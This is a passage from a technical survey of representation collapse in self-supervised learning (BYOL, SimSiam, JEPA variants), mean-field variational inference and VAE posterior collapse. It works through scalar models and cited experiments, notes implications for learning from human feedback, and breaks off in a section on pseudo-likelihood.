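Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, then removed the moving average. In their SimSiam the target is the current online network itself, behind a stop-gradient. Both groups took their methods apart to see which pieces mattered (BYOL trained for 300 epochs here and SimSiam for 100):

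| Method | Version | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Complete | 72.5 |
| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2 |
| BYOL | Target copied from the online network at every step | 0.3 |
| BYOL | Copied target, faster-learning predictor | 66.5 |
| SimSiam | Complete | 67.7 |
| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1 |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1 |

When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, the loss dropped almost at once to its minimum and the outputs became constant, so a classifier trained on them could only guess, with 0.1% accuracy. Removing the predictor has the same effect because SimSiam's loss uses each view once as input and once as target. Without a predictor, the gradient points in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient, at half the size.

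The moving average seems less important than the stop-gradient and predictor. BYOL failed when its target was a direct copy of the online network, but it worked with a copied target when its predictor learned faster, and SimSiam also works with a copied target. BYOL and SimSiam also differ in optimiser and weight decay, so the table doesn't isolate one cause.

Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between solving two problems, much as a clustering algorithm alternates between assigning points and moving cluster centres. They acknowledged that this doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse, which "still remains as an empirical observation". *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) disputes their account and analyses the gradient instead. It splits each embedding into the average over all images and a remainder, and finds that the predictor adds one gradient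 component that pushes embeddings away from that average and another that decorrelates their dimensions. A predictor that only adds a learned constant vector was enough to prevent collapse.

### A model with two numbers

The mechanism is easiest to follow when the encoder and the predictor are single numbers. Let the encoder multiply its input by $w$ and the predictor multiply the result by $p$. The two views $x$ and $x'$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The loss is

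$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx - wx')^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2\,(p^2 - 2pr + 1),$$

and its minimum is 0, at $w = 0$, where every input gets the same embedding. Ordinary gradient descent on this loss gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -w\,\big[(p-r)^2 + 1 - r^2\big].$$

Unless the two views are perfectly correlated, the bracketed term is positive, so $w$ shrinks to zero from any starting value. At $r = 0.8$, $w$ halves in less than two units of time.

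Part of that shrinkage comes from the target. Gradient descent can reduce the error by making the prediction better or by making the target smaller, and a smaller target is always available. A stop-gradient removes that option. Adding weight decay $k$, a standard setting that steadily shrinks all weights, the updates become

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w\,[\,p(r-p) - k\,], \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = w^2(r-p) - kp.$$

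If $p$ is between 0 and $r$, the prediction is too small on average, and training can enlarge it by raising either number. The encoder now grows whenever $p(r-p)$ exceeds $k$.

Multiplying the first equation by $2w$ and the second by $2p$ and subtracting gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w^2 - p^2) = -2k\,(w^2 - p^2),$$

so weight decay drives $w^2$ and $p^2$ together. The system can then rest away from zero only where $p(r-p) = k$, which has the solutions

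$$p_\pm = \frac{r \pm \sqrt{r^2 - 4k}}{2}.$$

The larger solution is stable. The smaller one is a threshold: a balanced start (one with $w = p$) below it collapses, and a balanced start above it grows. For $r = 0.8$:

| Weight decay $k$ | Threshold | Stable value of $p$ and $w$ | Loss at the stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.115 |
| 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.732 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.645 | 0.080 |
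| 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| above 0.16 | none | collapse from every start | – |

(The first row also assumes a balanced start, since without decay nothing brings $w^2$ and $p^2$ together.)

Choosing between runs by their loss can favor a collapsed encoder. With $k = 0.1$, when $w$ and $p$ both start at 0.2, just above the threshold, the encoder grows to 0.645 and the loss rises from 0.014 to 0.080. When they both start at 0.1, the encoder collapses and the loss falls from 0.004 to zero.

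This happens because the updates don't descend any loss. If they did, the derivative of the first update with respect to $p$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $w$. The two derivatives are $w(r-2p)$ and $2w(r-p)$, which differ by $wr$. Grill and colleagues had guessed that BYOL's updates don't descend any loss. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general neither stop-gradient nor moving-average training minimises any smooth function.

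The encoder's sign is still arbitrary. An encoder at $-0.645$ is as stable as one at $0.645$. Since $dw/dt$ is proportional to $w$, the encoder never crosses zero, so it keeps the sign of its random initial weights.

### How fast the predictor and target should move

Suppose the predictor learns $a$ times faster than the encoder, with the same weight decay. The balance becomes $w^2 = p^2/a$, so the threshold for $w$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt{a}$. With $a = 4$ and $k = 0.1$, balanced starts avoid collapse when $w$ is above 0.078 instead of 0.155. But the encoder also stops growing at a smaller weight, 0.32 instead of 0.645. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) describe the same trade-off for larger linear networks in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*.

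The evidence for keeping the predictor perfect throughout training is poor, although Grill and colleagues gave an argument for keeping it nearly perfect. The best predictor outputs the average target given the online embedding, so the remaining error is the variance of the target that the embedding leaves unexplained. An encoder can't reduce that variance by throwing information away. In the scalar model, however, the best predictor is $p = r$, which makes $p(r-p)$ zero and leaves only weight decay acting on the encoder. A real encoder has more room, since it can explain more of the target by encoding something new. Even so, when Tian and colleagues inserted the best linear predictor at every step, they got 41% on STL-10, compared with 74–75% for a linear predictor trained in the usual way. Grill and colleagues tried a similar predictor without a moving average on ImageNet and got 52.5%,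 well above collapse but well below BYOL.

A moving-average target doesn't change the resting points, because the target equals the encoder once both stop moving, but it does change how the encoder approaches them. While the encoder grows, the target lags behind, and a target at a fraction $\tau$ of the encoder's size replaces $r$ with $r\tau$ in the equations. At $\tau = 0.9$ the stable point is 0.532, and it rises towards 0.645 as the target catches up. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum, because the goal set for the encoder is modest early on and larger later. The drawback is that the threshold is also higher, at 0.188 instead of 0.155. When the encoder shrinks, the lagging target is larger than the encoder, and at $\tau = 1.1$ the threshold drops to 0.134.

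Ponce and colleagues simulated a close relative of the scalar model, with a two-dimensional embedding, from 10,000 random settings. Moving-average training reached the stable solution in 92.8% of trials and plain stop-gradient training in 82.0%. All the other runs collapsed. Fewer than half of the settings in the stated ranges have a non-zero resting point, so Ponce and colleagues presumably counted only those where success was possible. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often both methods succeed.

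They also trained V-JEPA, a video model, with each method for 300,000 steps, and neither run converged. The loss reached its lowest value early. Accuracy at recognising actions rose in both runs, then levelled off with the moving average and declined with the plain stop-gradient. So their theorem that these methods generally avoid collapse *if they converge* doesn't cover either run.

### From one feature to many

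Tian and colleagues studied the version where $w$ and $p$ are matrices. They assumed that the data vary equally in all directions, the target stays proportional to the encoder, and the predictor is symmetric. Under some further conditions, the predictor's principal directions line up with those of the embeddings, and the system splits into separate *modes*, each a direction in the embedding whose strength follows the scalar equations.

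Collapse can be partial because each mode has its own starting strength, so some modes can begin above the threshold and others below it. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a linear predictor on STL-10, some directions grew and others shrank towards zero.

Several of the theory's predictions held in real networks. The theory predicted that forcing the predictor to be symmetric would be harmless with a moving average but cause trouble without one, and a symmetric predictor reached 75.1% accuracy on STL-10 with the moving average and 36.6% without it. A faster-learning predictor repaired the failing version, as predicted. Weight decay also helped, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 74.5% in the ordinary version with a moving average, although in the theory too much decay makes collapse unavoidable.

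They then stopped training the predictor altogether. Their method, DirectPred, measures the strength $s_j$ of each mode in the embeddings and sets the predictor to

$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon \max_i s_i.$$

In the scalar model, this sets $p = |w|$ plus a small amount set by $\epsilon$. The addition can keep the encoder from collapsing because its growth rate, $p(r-p) - k$, depends on $p$ alone. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a shrinking encoder grow, however small $w$ is. On STL-10, accuracy rose from 76.8% with $\epsilon = 0$ to 77.9% with 0.1, then fell to 75.1% with 0.5. On ImageNet, after 300 epochs, DirectPred reached 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

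### Drive and decay

*Drive vs. Decay* extends this kind of analysis to JEPAs whose views come from hiding part of the input. It asks whether an encoder with almost no signal will start to grow. Near the collapsed point, each mode has a *drive* $\gamma$, the strength with which the target enlarges it, and a *decay* $\sigma$, the strength with which the prediction error shrinks it. If $\beta$ is the speed of the moving average, the growth rate $\lambda$ solves

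$$\lambda^2 + (\beta + \sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1 - \mu) = 0, \qquad \mu = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}.$$

When drive and decay are real numbers, a positive solution exists exactly when $\mu > 1$. This condition doesn't depend on $\beta$, so the moving average affects how quickly a mode escapes but not whether it does. The ratio $\mu$ is the product of two factors, one for how much of a feature is preserved between the two views and one for the shape of the predictor.

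In the scalar model, the drive is $pr$, the decay is $p^2$ and $\mu = r/p$. Weight decay on the encoder tightens the requirement to $\mu > 1 + k/\sigma$, which rearranges to $p(r-p) > k$, the same condition as before.

*Drive vs. Decay* treats seven known safeguards as changes to this ratio or to the threshold it must exceed. They are predictor scaling, the moving average, weight decay, VICReg, SIGReg and two ways of initializing the predictor's weights. Weight decay raises the threshold, while VICReg and SIGReg lower it. Scaling the predictor's weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the drive by $\alpha$ and the decay by $\alpha^2$, so $\mu$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$. The paper therefore recommends starting with small predictor weights.

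That recommendation works only if weight decay is weak. With $r = 0.8$, $k = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$, the ratio is 8, but it would have to exceed 11 for the encoder to grow, so the encoder shrinks. The encoder can also collapse later even if the ratio is high enough at the start. Raising $p$ to 0.4, with $w = 0.001$, gives a ratio of 2, above the required 1.625. The encoder grows by about 39%, but weight decay shrinks the predictor at the same time, and once $p$ falls below 0.155 the encoder starts shrinking and collapses. The theory proves that a trained predictor hardly moves while the encoder is tiny, but only if nothing except the prediction loss acts on the predictor. The experiments used a weight decay setting of 0.00001, so weight decay probably had little effect there.

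Modes can also differ in how well the two views agree on them. Suppose the brightness of the light has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views of a button press, but its colour has a correlation of only 0.6, perhaps because the recolouring that creates the views is strong. At $k = 0.1$, a feature survives only if its correlation is at least $2\sqrt{k} = 0.63$, so the encoder keeps brightness and loses colour, whatever its starting weights. This partial collapse preserves the information about the battery but discards the information about what the builder wanted.

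### Tests of the ratio, and where it stops working

The main experiment trained more than 800 variants of Tabular-JEPA, a model with linear encoders that learns from rows of a table with some columns hidden. The data came from three tables, helena, aloi and jannis. Across the grid of settings, probe accuracy dropped sharply near the line $\mu = 1$. The number of modes above the line should limit the rank of the representation, and its correlation with the effective rank was 0.91 on both helena and aloi. The correlation was only 0.62 on jannis, where the strongest directions are nearly equal, which makes individual modes hard to tell apart.

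For runs that hid few columns, the averages over five seeds were:

| Initial size of predictor | Final effective rank | Final loss | Accuracy (relative to the best on each table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.3 | 0.098 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 14.3 | 0.069 | 0.79 |
| Large | 5.9 | 0.031 | 0.59 |

The loss was two thirds lower at the worst setting than at the best, so a low loss can accompany a poor result in trained models, as it can in the scalar model.

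The threshold is less exact outside linear models. T-JEPA, the transformer version, still did better with a small predictor. But in its runs with a small predictor and many hidden columns, the effective rank rose from 7.7 to 17.1 even though three quarters of the modes started with a ratio of 0.55 or less, well below the threshold of 1. The ratio ranked the settings well, but the actual boundary was not at 1.

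The same theory led to ResidualPred, a transformer predictor that starts out close to passing its input through unchanged. On a short ImageNet run it raised I-JEPA from 25.2% to 31.7%, more than SIGReg's 29.2%, and using both gave 32.2%. Its advantage narrowed when training lasted three times as long. It is also unclear whether ResidualPred works for the reason the theory gives. On images, the ratio measured at the start was similar for ResidualPred and the ordinary predictor, and a difference appeared only after a few steps of training the predictor alone. A good starting point was also not enough, because freezing the predictor at its starting weights made the representation collapse and removed the whole gain.

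Unlike a variance penalty, these methods therefore prevent collapse only under some training conditions. With the same architecture and loss, a model can learn or collapse depending on the initial weights, the predictor's learning rate and the weight decay. People who train image encoders can tune these settings because they can check the result with labelled photographs. Tuning is harder for someone using a moving-average teacher to train a reward model, because they usually lack a reliable check on the rewards.

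### Collapse that arrives late

A run that looks healthy for many epochs can still be collapsing. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) studied a case similar to learning from feedback, because its labels have no fixed meaning. Each class label has a learned embedding, and training moves each image's embedding and its label's embedding closer together. The loss falls to zero if all images and labels map to the same point.

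They trained standard networks this way on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Accuracy *on the training images* rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept dropping. Meanwhile, the label embeddings moved closer together.

They trace the decline to what they call frustration. Suppose the network can't distinguish two images with different labels. It gives them about the same embedding, and each image pulls its label's embedding towards that point, which brings the two label embeddings closer together. Their simplified model doesn't collapse if every image can fit its label. A few contradictory images are enough to cause collapse, but they pull weakly, so it is slow and becomes visible only after the network has learned the easy images. With more contradictory images, the learning and collapse phases merge.

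Adding a shared linear predictor and a stop-gradient prevented this collapse on the digits. Accuracy stayed high, the labels stopped converging, and the loss levelled off well above the value it reached in the collapsing run. This was a single run of 200 epochs, and Yao and colleagues warn that an occasional run may still collapse if trained for long enough.

Human feedback is likely to contain a lot of frustration, because the same answer often gets different ratings from different people, or from one person on different days. A system that learns what "approve" and "disapprove" mean from such ratings could separate them well at first and then slowly merge them, while its loss steadily improves the whole time. A single check early in training would miss this.

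## Mean-field inference and latent variables that stop carrying information

When a signal's meaning is uncertain, a learner could keep several readings open instead of settling on one. Bayesian inference does this in principle by treating the meaning as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity with a probability for each possible value, and using data to update those probabilities. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, so practical systems approximate it. The common approximations can bring back the failures that keeping several readings open was supposed to prevent, because they may pick a reading arbitrarily or stop using the latent variable at all.

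### The variational bound

Let $x$ be the data and $z$ the latent variable, with a *prior* $p(z)$ for what the learner believes before seeing $x$ and a *posterior* $p(z \mid x)$ for what it should believe afterwards. Computing the posterior requires $p(x)$, a sum over every possible $z$. Variational inference avoids that sum by choosing a simpler distribution $q(z)$ and moving it as close to the posterior as it can. Since $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$, taking logarithms and averaging over $q$ gives

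$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. It is known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and has two useful forms:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z)] + H(q).$$

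If the model $p$ is fixed, any change to $q$ that raises the bound also brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

The entropy $H(q)$ protects against overconfidence. Without it, the best $q$ would put all its probability on the single most likely value of $z$. But this is a different entropy from the one that keeps image encoders from collapsing. LeJEPA and EBReg spread embeddings out *across* inputs, which raises $H(Z)$. The variational bound spreads out the beliefs about *each* input, which raises $H(Z \mid X)$, and since $I(Z;X) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, this on its own removes information. The KL form of the bound makes the price explicit. Averaged over inputs,

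$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I_q(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q(z \mid x)$ over all inputs. Every nat of information in $z$ costs one nat, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the prediction of $x$ by at least that much.

### Mean-field updates

When $z$ has many parts, the usual simplification is the *mean-field approximation*, which treats them as independent: $q(z) = \prod_j q_j(z_j)$. The standard algorithm improves one factor at a time while holding the others fixed. The best choice for factor $j$ is

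$$q_j(z_j) \propto \exp\big\{\mathbb{E}_{-j}[\log p(x, z)]\big\},$$

where the expectation is over all the other factors. Each update raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, but as *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, points out, the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. (Pseudo-likelihood, the subject of the next section, also handles variables one at a time, but conditions each on actual values of the others instead of averaging over them.)

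### Upright or reversed, good or bad

Suppose the learner with two buttons sees a green light and has no anchor. Let $s = 1$ if its interpretation is upright and $-1$ if it is reversed, and let $g = 1$ if the outcome was good and $-1$ if it was bad. Green suggests either that the interpretation is upright and the outcome good, or that the interpretation is reversed and the outcome bad. The data therefore bear only on whether $s$ and $g$ agree:

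$$p(s, g) \propto e^{J s g}.$$

The coupling $J$ measures how strongly the data tie the two variables together. Flipping both signs leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so for any $J$ the true probability that the interpretation is upright is one half, and the true mean of each variable is 0. Their correlation is $\tanh J$.

A mean-field posterior has only the two means, $m_s$ and $m_g$, to work with. Its updates are $m_s = \tanh(J m_g)$ and $m_g = \tanh(J m_s)$, which settle where

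$$m = \tanh(Jm).$$

Up to $J = 1$, the only solution is $m = 0$. The individual means are correct, but the approximation has lost everything the data showed about $s$ and $g$. At $J = 1$, the probability that they agree is 88% under the exact posterior and 50% under the mean-field posterior.

Above $J = 1$, the even solution becomes unstable and two mirror-image solutions appear. At $J = 2$ they are $m = 0.96$ and $m = -0.96$. The true correlation is also 0.96, so the approximation in effect treats strong evidence that the variables agree as strong evidence about each variable's value.

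| Interpretation, outcome | True probability | Mean-field, positive solution | Even solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good | 0.491 | 0.958 | 0.25 |
| Reversed, bad | 0.491 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Upright, bad | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| Reversed, good | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.25 |

The lopsided solution achieves a better bound because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ heavily penalises $q$ for placing probability on combinations that are rare under $p$. The even solution puts half its probability on mismatches, and its divergence from $p$ is 1.33 nats. The lopsided solution reduces this to 0.67 nats, close to $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

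Which side wins depends on the starting point. If the learner begins 50.5% confident that the outcome was good, ten updates bring its confidence to 98%. *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference* (Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2020) fully analyzes the dynamics of this two-variable model. It proves that the updates converge to the even solution from every starting point when the coupling is up to 1, but move away from it from nearly every starting point when the coupling is higher. Updating both variables at once, which people sometimes do to save time, can be worse. If one mean starts positive and the other negative, each takes the other's sign at every step and the algorithm cycles forever.

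A factorised posterior cannot express "either both or neither", which is the uncertainty that arises when a learner infers a signal's meaning and its advice together. Mean-field inference can therefore settle arbitrarily on one interpretation, even when the coupling is weak, because one interpretation $s$ usually applies to many outcomes, $g_1, \dots, g_n$, each tied to $s$ with strength $J$. The update for $s$ is $m_s = \tanh(J\sum_i m_{g_i})$, and the 50/50 solution is unstable once $J > 1/\sqrt{n}$. More unlabelled feedback makes the arbitrary choice firmer. With 100 outcomes and $J = 0.2$, the mean-field posterior puts more than 99.9% probability on one interpretation, while the exact posterior is still at 50%.

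Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, found the same symmetry breaking in a system that switches between two states with a small probability $\Delta$. Their equation is the one above with $J = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}$, so the threshold is at $\Delta = 0.12$. The error is milder with continuous variables. If two Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.99, the factorised posterior has the correct means but only 2% of each variable's true variance.

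The two-variable case can be fixed by keeping the dependence and using $q(s)\prod_i q(g_i \mid s)$. This form is exact here and needs only two numbers per outcome instead of one. *Fitting latent non-Gaussian models using variational Bayes and Laplace approximations* (2022) uses the same idea, called *structured variational inference*, for variables linked in space or time. The computation grows quickly with the number of separate ambiguities, because $k$ yes-or-no questions about meaning have $2^k$ joint answers.

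### Pruning

In a 2001 note, David MacKay connected two side effects of factorised posteriors, symmetry breaking and the pruning of parameters. *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) shows how pruning works in a small network that predicts Boston house prices. The network had 13 inputs, 50 hidden units and a mean-field posterior over its weights. Training switched off 39 of the hidden units.

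Each hidden unit has one outgoing weight and many incoming ones. If the posterior for the outgoing weight is tightly concentrated at zero, the unit has no effect on predictions, so its incoming weights can return to the prior without reducing accuracy. The bound then includes a KL penalty for the outgoing weight but none for the incoming ones. To check that this wasn't a failure of optimisation, Trippe and Turner generated data from a known network and started the posterior at the true weights. Training still pruned many units, though fewer when there were more data. With little data, the posterior for most outgoing weights should be wide, but it was tightly concentrated at zero.

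In Trippe and Turner's comparison on the house prices, richer posteriors did worse. A posterior that modelled correlations within each layer had a test log-likelihood of −2.89, compared with −2.62 for plain mean-field and −2.54 for a cruder version with fixed variances. The cruder version cannot prune, because its fixed variances prevent the posterior for a weight from concentrating at zero. Trippe and Turner couldn't use a noise-reducing training trick with the correlated posterior, which may explain part of its deficit.

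### When the model is learned as well

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains two networks together to raise the bound. The encoder maps each input to a distribution $q(z \mid x)$, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each latent dimension. The decoder maps a sample of $z$ to a distribution over inputs, $p(x \mid z)$. Training can therefore raise the bound by changing $p$ as well as $q$, for example by making $p$ a model whose posterior is trivial to approximate.

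*Posterior collapse* is the extreme case, in which $q(z \mid x)$ equals the prior for every input. The KL term is then zero and $z$ carries no information about the input. More often, only some dimensions collapse. Collapse is a risk for preference models with a latent variable for each user. If $z$ is meant to capture how a person uses a rating scale, a model with a collapsed $z$ treats everyone alike.

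The oldest explanation attributes the problem to the KL term and the decoder. A decoder that predicts each word of a text from the preceding words can do well without $z$, so encoding information in $z$ increases the KL term but improves the predictions little. The problem is worst early in training, when the decoder is not yet good enough to use $z$ and the quickest improvement comes from reducing the KL. *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016) reports that latent units that switch off at this stage stay off for the rest of training, and *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) found it "almost impossible to resurrect them". *λ-VAE* (2026) likewise describes a feedback loop in which the split between used and unused dimensions drives further collapse.

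Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, showed that collapse can occur without a powerful decoder and without any approximation. They studied probabilistic PCA, in which $x$ is a linear function of $z$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In one dimension, if the data have variance $\lambda$ and the decoder multiplies $z$ by $w$, the exact log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

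$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(w^2 + \sigma^2) + \frac{\lambda}{w^2 + \sigma^2}\right].$$

The likelihood is highest at $w^2 = \lambda - \sigma^2$ if $\lambda > \sigma^2$, and at $w = 0$ otherwise. So when the noise setting is large enough to account for the variation, the decoder that maximises the exact likelihood ignores $z$. With several dimensions, any direction whose variance is below $\sigma^2$ can be lost this way. Lucas and colleagues proved that the KL term in a linear VAE's bound introduces no local maxima beyond those of the exact likelihood.

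They then trained non-linear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images.

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Collapsed dimensions (%) | Bound (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 89.9 | −1,450 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27.4 | −1,022 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0 | −38,613 |
| Learned, from 10 to 1.32 | 73.8 | −1,022 |
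| Learned, from 1 to 1.18 | 47.9 | −1,011 |
| Learned, from 0.001 to 1.21 | 27.0 | −1,039 |

In the linear model, learning the noise lets training escape points where it would otherwise get stuck. Learning the noise helped less here, since a high starting value for it still left most dimensions unused. The model with the best bound also had nearly half its dimensions collapsed, so some collapse just removes dimensions the data don't need.

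*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for total collapse, which is that the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. Experiments on several architectures agreed well with this. The paper describes a discontinuity in the KL at the boundary, but in the one-dimensional model above, the KL is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda/\sigma^2)$, which falls continuously to zero, and only its slope jumps. It is uncertain how far linear results apply to VAEs with more complex decoders. Wipf, in *Marginalization is not Marginal*, objects that most theory assumes a decoder so simple that the VAE reduces to probabilistic PCA, and analyses a richer decoder for which the VAE has no bad local minima.

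### A likelihood that doesn't depend on the latent variable

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, attribute posterior collapse to the model and the data together. They call a latent variable *non-identifiable* if $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every $z$, and prove that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if this holds. This follows directly from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$.

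Their example is a dataset with two well-separated clusters and a model with a two-valued $z$ and a very flexible decoder. One maximum-likelihood solution assigns each value of $z$ to a different cluster. In another, each value generates the whole dataset. The two solutions have equal likelihood, so maximum likelihood would not favour the informative one even with unlimited data.

The theorem nearly restates the definition of collapse, and it doesn't explain why training so often ends there. One reason is the variational bound, which equals the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence between $q$ and the exact posterior. In the collapsed solution the exact posterior is the prior, which $q$ can match perfectly, while in the informative solution $q$ may be slightly wrong. When the likelihoods tie, any such error gives the collapsed solution the higher bound.

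Wang and colleagues do not consider cases where the exact posterior is informative and only the approximation collapses. The two-variable example is such a case. With an even prior on $s$ and $g$ and a coupling of 1, the two variables have a correlation of 0.76 under the exact posterior, but the mean-field posterior is identical to the prior. Statisticians have a related concern that the data in a factor model may not determine where each person or object sits on a latent scale. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) treats posterior collapse as an instance of this problem and argues that each added layer of latent variables makes it more likely.

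### Remedies and their costs

*KL annealing*, or warm-up, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, which gives the decoder time to learn to use $z$ before the full penalty applies. During warm-up the objective is no longer a bound on the likelihood, and Lucas and colleagues found that collapse typically returned once the weight reached 1. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports an exception, in which the KL levelled off above zero after warm-up and changing the latent variable changed the predicted movements. Keeping the weight permanently below 1 also leaves more units active, but in *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* this did not improve the generated images, because the decoder learned to handle only values of $z$ near those of the training data.

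*Free bits*, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the KL of each dimension with $\max(\mathrm{KL}_k, \lambda)$. Reducing a dimension's KL below the floor $\lambda$ doesn't lower the loss, so the pressure to collapse stops there. Users have reported that this makes training less stable. A floor may also fail to revive a latent that has already collapsed. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which fits a small network to each visual puzzle separately, tried a KL floor, but no latent recovered after its KL had fallen to zero. The paper suggests that the decoder can't learn to use an empty latent, and that nothing then trains the encoder to fill it. It proposes, but doesn't test, a floor that starts high and decays.

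*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) drops the floor and learns a prior that depends on the visible part of the input. The prior can then move towards the posteriors, so they need not move towards it. This removes only the part of the KL term that comes from a mismatch between the average posterior and the prior. The term still penalizes information about the hidden part, so $z$ could still collapse if that information weren't useful enough. The model also keeps a moving-average target because the KL term does not constrain the encoder's embeddings, which could become constant even if $z$ did not.

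Restricting the decoder is a more direct approach. A weaker decoder relies more on $z$ but usually fits the data less well, and the linear results show that weakness alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues instead required the decoder to be *injective*, so that different values of $z$ always produce different distributions. On small images of clothing, this raised the share of active dimensions from 0.1 to 1.0 and the log-likelihood from −258.8 to −242.3. On questions and answers from Yahoo, the share rose from 0 to 0.8 but the log-likelihood rose only from −519.7 to −519.5, which shows how little a text model may gain from its latent variable. Training requires gradients of gradients, and the computation can grow with the square of the number of parameters. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) avoids the special architecture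 by adding a loss for reconstructing the latent variable.

An injective decoder can still depend very little on $z$. If it multiplies $z$ by 0.01 and adds noise of variance 1, every value of $z$ gives a different distribution, but the output carries only 0.00005 nats of information about $z$. Injectivity also doesn't determine the sign of $z$, because with a symmetric prior, replacing $z$ by $-z$ in both the encoder and the decoder leaves the bound unchanged.

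*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compared two measures of collapse on 180 trained models. The usual measure counts a dimension as active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.01 across the data. The other is based on the entropy of that mean. The two disagreed on fewer than 1% of dimensions. But after rescaling the dimensions classed as collapsed, Clapham and colleagues could still read class labels and other properties of the images from many of them.

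In the most collapsed dimensions, the encoder's mean varied by only about 0.006, while the samples passed to the decoder had a standard deviation near 1. A Gaussian signal that small carries about 0.00002 nats through the noise, so the decoder gets almost no information, but a classifier that reads the noiseless means can recover the label. A system that passes those means to a reward model could therefore depend on a dimension that is inactive by every standard measure.

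## Pseudo-likelihood when the labels are themselves chosen

Mean-field inference avoids a sum too large to compute by treating variables as independent. Pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag proposed in the mid-1970s for spatial data, avoids a similar sum while keeping the links between variables. It works well for its original purpose of estimating a model's parameters from observed data. Some recent methods instead use it to choose unobserved labels, and it can then favour uninformative ones.

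### Scoring each variable given the others

Many models of linked variables $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ specify only how well a combination fits together, through a function $F_\theta(y)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Turning that fit into a probability requires a normalising constant $Z_\theta$:

$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{F_\theta(y)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{y'} e^{F_\theta(y')}.$$

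With 100 yes-or-no variables the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms, and training would have to recompute it whenever $\theta$ changed. Besag's alternative is to multiply together each variable's probability given all the others:

$$\mathrm{PL}(\theta; y) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{-i}), \qquad p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{-i}) = \frac{e^{F_\theta(y)}}{\sum_{y_i'} e^{F_\theta(y_i',\, y_{-i})}},$$

where $y_{-i}$ means every variable except $y_i$. A conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities, so $Z_\theta$ cancels. The sum that remains has only as many terms as $y_i$ has values.

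Suppose the data come from the model with true parameters $\theta^*$. On average, the log pseudo-likelihood of $\theta^*$ exceeds that of any other $\theta$ by

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid y_{-i})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{-i})\big),$$

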